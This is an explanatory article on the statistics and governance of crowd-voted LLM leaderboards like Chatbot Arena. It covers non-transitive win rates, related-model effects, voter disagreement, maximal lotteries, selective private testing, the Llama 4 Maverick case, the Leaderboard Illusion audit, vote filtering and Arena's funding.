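*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose head-to-head Arena results can't be put in a consistent order. The finding is based on raw win rates, though, and chance alone will produce some such triples when models are closely matched. One model in the same data still beat all the others.

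Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether one score per model can fit a set of win rates. The log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of models. In the three-group example they add up to 3 × 0.69, or 2.08, so one score per model cannot fit them. Xing applied the idea to 15,001 Arena votes among 32 models and found more cyclic structure than chance would explain.

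Accounting for cycles seems to be of little practical use. When Bakshi and colleagues used Arena votes to test rating methods that allow for cycles, the methods predicted new votes hardly any better than a single score per model did.

A single score can also give the wrong order when there is no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 73% of the time. A beats both rivals, so it should come first. But if all pairs meet equally often, B wins 59% of its votes and A wins only 55%, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B 19 Elo points ahead of A.

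Xing attributes such patterns to attention. Voters may easily notice how B differs from C but miss most of how A differs from either. A result near 50:50 can therefore mean that a difference is small or that it is hard to see, and you can't tell which from the votes alone.

### Near-copies of the same model

Another way to get the same pattern is for B and C to be close relatives. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. They labelled each pair of models by its relationship before looking at any votes, then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

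log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. If k is above 1, votes between the two models are more one-sided than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

| Relationship | Pairs | k, ties dropped | k, ties as half-wins | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
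| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 44% |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 43% |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.06 | not given |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 | 1 | 35% |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

The likely reason is that voters compare near-copies on the few points where they differ. The economist Gérard Debreu illustrated this in 1960 with recordings of music. Most people will choose the better of two recordings of the same piece, but their choice between either recording and a different piece depends largely on taste. Similarly, two versions of a chatbot share most of their habits, so a voter's liking for those habits helps both equally and the remaining differences decide the vote.

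In Thurstone's model, the impression each item makes on a judge varies. If the impressions made by two related AI models have a correlation of 0.47, the variance of the difference between them is 47% smaller than if they were uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the difference is then 27% smaller, so the same average lead, measured in standard deviations, is 1/0.73, or 1.37, times as large.

The higher tie rate between related models fits the same explanation, and it also explains why the multipliers depend on the tie rule. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks a small lead by about the tie rate, so it shrinks leads between related models more. With 44% ties instead of 35%, the multiplier for versions should fall from 1.37 to about 1.37 × 0.56/0.65, or 1.18. Bakshi and colleagues found almost exactly that.

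With Davidson's tie model, the multiplier for versions is 1.21 if we count all ties and 1.43 if we leave out "both bad" votes. The multiplier is above 1 under every rule, but its size is uncertain. The data include only 17 pairs of versions, and the 95% interval for the 1.37 estimate runs from 1.20 to 1.76.

The timing of votes apparently doesn't explain the result, even though Arena samples new models heavily after launch. Giving each model a separate score for every week left the version multiplier at 1.36, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. In votes from 2025, similar wording alone predicted which pairs would be more one-sided, and knowing which models were related added little.

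The correction hardly changes the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so adding the multipliers moved models' scores by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8. No two related models changed places.

The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. A 50-point lead normally means a 57% win rate, but a multiplier of 1.37 would raise that to 60%. When Bakshi and colleagues scored newer releases only on their votes against unrelated models, they found a multiplier of about 1.1 for related models of all kinds, which would put the win rate at 58%.

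Votes that compare two models directly avoid the problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models gave their win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimating it from votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes were used, so direct votes become more accurate beyond roughly 400 votes.

### Voters who disagree

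Arena's formula treats disagreement between voters as noise around a shared order, which can hide which model is better for people on average. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose B 99 times out of 100. A wins 54.4% of the votes. But the first group's log-odds are 2.20 in favour of A and the second group's are 4.60 in favour of B, so the average across all users is 0.52 in favour of B.

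*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to recover that average. Each user has to judge the same pair on the same task several times, because with one vote per user, however many users there are, the votes would look the same as if everybody chose A 54.4% of the time. Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two models, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats per user on average.

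Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user across all pairs and prompts, so this method would need a different kind of study. The repeated judgments must also be independent, which is hard to arrange when readers remember what they chose. The method further assumes that consistent preferences are strong, which may not be true.

### A leaderboard for minorities too

Pooled votes can also hide disagreement between users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the majority's order. If users try only the top three, those in the majority will find their favourite, but the rest will see only their three least favourite models.

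*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares this population with another that produces the same win rate for every pair. In the second population, every user's favourite is a, b or c, so a top three of a, b and c suits everyone. A method that uses only pooled win rates can't distinguish the two populations.

Their remedy is local stability, a property from voting theory. A top k is stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of its members. In the first population, 40% of users, which is more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the top three is unstable. Replacing c with f would make it stable.

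The proposed method collects a series of comparisons from each sampled user, choosing each new pair based on earlier answers. It builds a single ranking in rounds, each adding models for users poorly served by the models already chosen. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because it has to choose the pairs itself, which it can't do with stored Arena votes. For the top 20 models in a public set of Arena votes, they fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the ordinary Bradley–Terry order was unstable at the top four and top five. With more variation it was unstable only at the top five, and with a great deal of variation it was stable everywhere.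 The new rankings were stable in every case.

This shows that the problem could arise on Arena, but real voters may not fall into such groups. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. For a complete ranking, it only limits a dissatisfied group to about 64/k of the voters, which is no limit at all for a top ten (k = 10). The main evidence for the method is therefore the simulations.

### Lotteries over models

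A maximal lottery replaces the ranking with a probability for each model. It uses the win margin for every pair of models to set the probabilities so that a model drawn at random according to them wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the three-group cycle, each model gets a probability of one third. Against A, the draw is equally likely to be A itself (an even match), B (which loses to A at 2 to 1) or C (which beats A at 2 to 1), so it wins exactly half the time overall.

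If one model beats every other, the lottery chooses it with probability 1, so it would choose A in the example where Bradley–Terry put B above A. Exact copies of a model can't distort the result, because they only share the probability that the original would have had. With Bradley–Terry, however, adding two copies of A to the leaderboard in that example and comparing every pair equally often would put A back above B.

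But a lottery based on pooled votes can still neglect a group of voters. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a "robust lottery" in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. It uses a separate table of win margins for each group and sets the probabilities to give the best result for whichever group does worst. An analyst can also limit how far the mix of groups may shift from the one in the data.

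When Arena votes were divided into four groups by prompt language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. This is fairly good evidence that preferences differ between the language groups, since noise in the first set of votes wouldn't have carried over to the held-back votes.

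For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, when two votes were drawn from different language groups, the majorities of those groups preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 among people who wrote in languages other than English. These are the most extreme pairs, so most pairs will differ less.

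A company could use the probabilities directly by sending each model the matching share of its users. Someone who needs only one model can treat the models with positive probability as a shortlist instead of drawing one at random. The lottery still depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Language was the only identifying information about voters in the Arena data, and an analyst can't make a lottery robust for groups that the data doesn't identify.

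### Five rankings in place of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose a small "portfolio" of rankings. They took about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, plus the ties, and fitted 389 rankings, one to all the votes (the global ranking) and the others to subgroups such as Thai prompts or Arabic prompts about code. Their method picks a few of these rankings that together cover as many votes as possible. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a set probability of winning, such as 65%. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

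The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings fits it. Two rankings in opposite orders, with wide gaps between the models, would cover almost every vote even if the voters had tossed coins. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings. Some subgroups had as few as 50 votes, too few to connect all 52 models through comparisons, so the fitted gaps will often be huge by chance. One five-ranking portfolio consisted of Thai prompts, Dutch prompts about creativity, Japanese prompts about maths, Arabic prompts about code and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge. These seem unlikely to represent the tastes of nearly everyone on Arena.

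Two of the paper's other arguments against global rankings are also weak. It reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair. But if A beats B by 64 votes to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel, and a single score per model fits that result exactly. The paper also says that a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place means a win rate of only 53%. That figure comes from using natural logarithms, and on the Elo scale the rate is 57%.

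Moondra and colleagues also produce portfolios of AI models. They estimate the probability that each voter would like a given model at least as much as the one she voted for, and count her as covered if it is 80% or more. Six models chosen this way covered 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the algorithm, compared with 21% for the six highest-rated models. These estimates come from the same 389 rankings, so they have the same weaknesses. Still, choosing models that complement each other is sensible. The top of the global list included three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a user who disliked one would probably dislike the others.

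The paper's strongest point is that models' rankings vary by language. Grok-4 ranked third of 52 models overall but last when only votes in Arabic, Hausa and related languages were counted. Part of that drop may be chance. A test on held-out votes, like the one for robust lotteries, would show how much.

### The case for one score

The best argument for a single score is that it predicts most results well. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes between two unrelated models with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If one score per model is enough, the direct log-odds should rise with the implied ones at a slope of 1, and the measured slope was 0.99. More flexible rating models, with hundreds of extra parameters, barely improved predictions of new votes and did worse on pairs left out of the data used to fit them.

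A list of scores is much easier to read than a set of probabilities or a table of every pair's win rate, and it lets readers compare models that were never paired directly. The alternatives require more data to provide their guarantees, either several votes from each person or enough votes to measure every group separately.

A score can predict votes well even when voters disagree. If 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, a 70-point Elo gap correctly predicts A's win rate, but B is still the better choice for the second group. The score doesn't show which group a particular user belongs to.

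Separate leaderboards for each task or language deal with much of this problem while keeping the familiar format, and Arena already publishes many of them. Haghtalab and colleagues also mention Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that predicts a ranking for each prompt. Splitting the votes makes each score less precise. If Arena divided a model's votes equally among ten categories, an interval of ±5 points would widen to about ±16 in each, and 16 points is nearly half the gap between first and fifteenth place on its text leaderboard. Splitting also can't help when people with the same task and language want different things.

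A reader choosing a model can start with the category closest to her own work and treat every model whose interval overlaps the leader's as a candidate. If several candidates are versions of the same model, she can try one of them and then a model from a different company, which is more likely to suit her than another version if the first doesn't.

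## How entry rules and selective reporting skew a leaderboard

A leaderboard can be misleading even when the votes are honest and the calculation is correct, because developers choose which versions of their models to enter and, in some cases, which results to publish. The organizer also decides how often each model appears, when to retire it and which votes to discard.

### The best of ten private tests

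Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If all ten have the same true rating and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 8 points, too high. That is more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place in late November 2026, which was 7 points.

The confidence interval gives no warning of this, because the formula treats the published version as the only one tested.

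| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score | Chance that its whole 95% interval is above the true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 12% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 22% |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 50% |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 72% |

In practice the versions usually differ, so private testing also helps the developer find a better one. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten scores is on average 17 points above the versions' average rating. Luck accounts for 5²/(10² + 5²), or a fifth, of that lead. The chosen version is about 14 points better than average, at least for Arena's voters, and its score is about 3 points too high.

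### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also publish a score for one model and release another. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, which announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, gave an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Meta mentioned the experimental version in a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its cost, so readers could easily miss the distinction.

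The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many models had similar scores, so the 30-place drop exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Still, style control had moved the experimental version down only three places, so style control was no substitute for testing the released model.

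LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, replies and votes. The model's replies were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed early technical problems for the uneven quality that users reported, but those problems don't explain why Meta advertised a score from a different model.

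### What the audit of Chatbot Arena found

At the end of the same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges.

To find unreleased models, the researchers sampled 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and noted which developer each anonymous model named in its replies. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to an academic lab. Another 16 Meta models on the vision leaderboard brought its total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer, as some of LMArena's own test models did when they named OpenAI or Google. The sample also covers the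 weeks before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta probably tested more than usual.

Some developers' models also appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while the busiest model from the nonprofit lab Allen AI reached about 3%. Picking the busiest day exaggerates a model's usual share, and OpenAI's figure came from only 100 battles on the day after the date in the model's name, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

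A model that appears more often brings its developer more data. Developers who run their own models receive every prompt Arena sends them, while those who rely on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because some are submitted again. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

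To test how useful such data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena battles. A model judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's prompts, which also come from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
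|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that developers can overfit to Arena, improving on its prompts without making a generally better model. The experiment is stronger evidence for the improvement on Arena prompts than for the lack of general improvement. Training on chats is unlikely to improve answers to multiple-choice questions, so the flat MMLU scores don't show whether the model also got better at ordinary conversations elsewhere.

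The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88–89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retirement can distort ratings if users' prompts change afterwards, because a retired model can't collect votes on the newer kinds of prompt. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. But the simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the result shows only that the problem is possible.

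### LMArena's reply

LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, which was that a developer could test dozens of versions, release the highest-scoring one and hide the other scores. LMArena later answered the paper in more detail.

LMArena said that any developer could privately test as many versions as its system could handle, and that large labs tested more because they built more. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The audit shows that developers used private testing very unequally, but not that LMArena refused anyone. But LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that everyone could test several versions, so some developers may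 not have known.

LMArena disputed a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more to a model's score. The paper's main text now gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though one of its summary boxes still gives 100 points from 10. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

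Singh and colleagues and LMArena are much closer on how much luck can add. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the gain for so few versions. The exact factor gives 14 points, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11. In the 50-point example, only about 3 points would come from luck if each version had 3,000 votes, and the rest from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

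LMArena is therefore right that most of a large gain would have to come from a better model, where "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. But a developer who can choose among 20 versions still has an advantage over one who enters a single version. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one this way.

LMArena is right that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive, but this happens slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. An 11-point error at 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points at 5,000 votes and about 1 point at 30,000. The error is largest at launch, when developers advertise the score.

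Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied correctly that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer could still publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that was barely statistically significant.

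LMArena put open models' share of the data at 40.9% and criticised the paper for reporting 8.8%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable motive, but the practice still gives the leading developers more data.

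The paper reports that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that the test, Arena-Hard, used fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a model would gain on the public leaderboard, but it does make some gain plausible, since Arena-Hard's rankings closely match Arena's.

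LMArena shared the scores of private versions only with their developers, so outsiders can't use them to check how often developers released the top scorer or how far ahead it was.

### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer receives an unreleased model's score |
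| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated limit beyond system capacity |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No quotas |
| Favour pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena tests an unreleased model under an anonymous label until its rating is stable or the developer withdraws it. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Every battle includes at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles can also include an unreleased one.

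The rules on matching versions address what happened with Maverick. To list a model before its full release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks of the score's publication and give Arena access for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if the developer misses either deadline or releases a different version, and can relist it after a new test. Publicly launched models must also stay available for 30 days.

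Arena may retire a model from battles when the model is no longer accessible, when it has a newer successor, or when several developers offer cheaper and strictly better competitors. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also limits the leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and come from the company that built them.

The "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025, addresses lucky scores. LMArena had proposed a warning only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, to last until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The tag is stricter because it covers every model first tested anonymously, but Arena doesn't state how many fresh votes a model needs before the tag is removed. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the error immediately. Arena did this for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, when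 it recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, but its changelog gives no reason.

### Suspicious votes

Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found that changing models' ranks through coordinated votes takes few resources. Consistent with this, removing two votes changed the leader in one set of Arena data.

Arena's defences include checks for automated visitors, limits on votes from one internet address and detection of malicious users. On 17 September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, which suggests that they ignore the answers when voting. The rankings barely changed in January 2026 when Arena started applying its filters more consistently, including the one for replies that reveal a model's identity, and extended the removal of duplicate votes to image and video generation.

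Such filters can remove careless voters and obvious campaigns, but a dishonest vote may look just like an honest one. A filter can also remove real people with unusual tastes. Outsiders can't easily check how well the filters work, because Arena cleans its data before releasing it.

### Who pays for the leaderboard

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on feedback from Arena users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

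Critics see a conflict of interest because some of the companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. TechCrunch made this criticism in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena says it has "structural neutrality". When it announced its October funding, it presented itself as the neutral third party that the world needs to test AI.

Payment could influence Arena's rules more easily than its voters, who don't know which models they are comparing. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, estimates that Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations its customers run, and that its early revenue came mainly from a few large customers. If those evaluations include tests of unreleased models, a strict limit on private testing would cost Arena money. That conflict of interest wouldn't prove that anyone has bought a better score.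 Arena publishes its code and some of the votes, which lets outsiders check the calculation but not how Arena sets its rules.

### Questions to ask about a published ranking

1. **Is the ranked model the one people can use?** Check the full name, date and settings. Arena lists some models separately at "high" and "max" reasoning effort, so a score at "max" may not apply to a cheaper setting.
2. **How many versions did the developer test, and where are the other scores?** If the developer doesn't disclose this, a lead of less than about 10 points at launch could be due to selection alone, even if the published interval looks narrow.
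3. **How many of the votes came after the release?** A score based only on later votes is free of the luck that helped a version win the private tests. If earlier votes are still included, it's worth checking the score again after a month or two.
4. **Which models are missing?** A model may be absent because it did badly in private, isn't available worldwide or has too few votes. The top model on the list may not be the best one available to a particular buyer.
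5. **Could the developer have trained on similar prompts or votes?** If so, compare the result with a test on prompts that the developer hasn't seen, ideally from the buyer's own work.
6. **Which votes did the organizer remove?** The organizer should publish the rule and the number of votes removed, and should choose the rule before seeing how it changes the ranking.
7. **Who pays the organizer, and who can change the rules?** A ranking is easier to trust if the same written rules apply to customers and non-customers, and if someone outside the company can check that they do.
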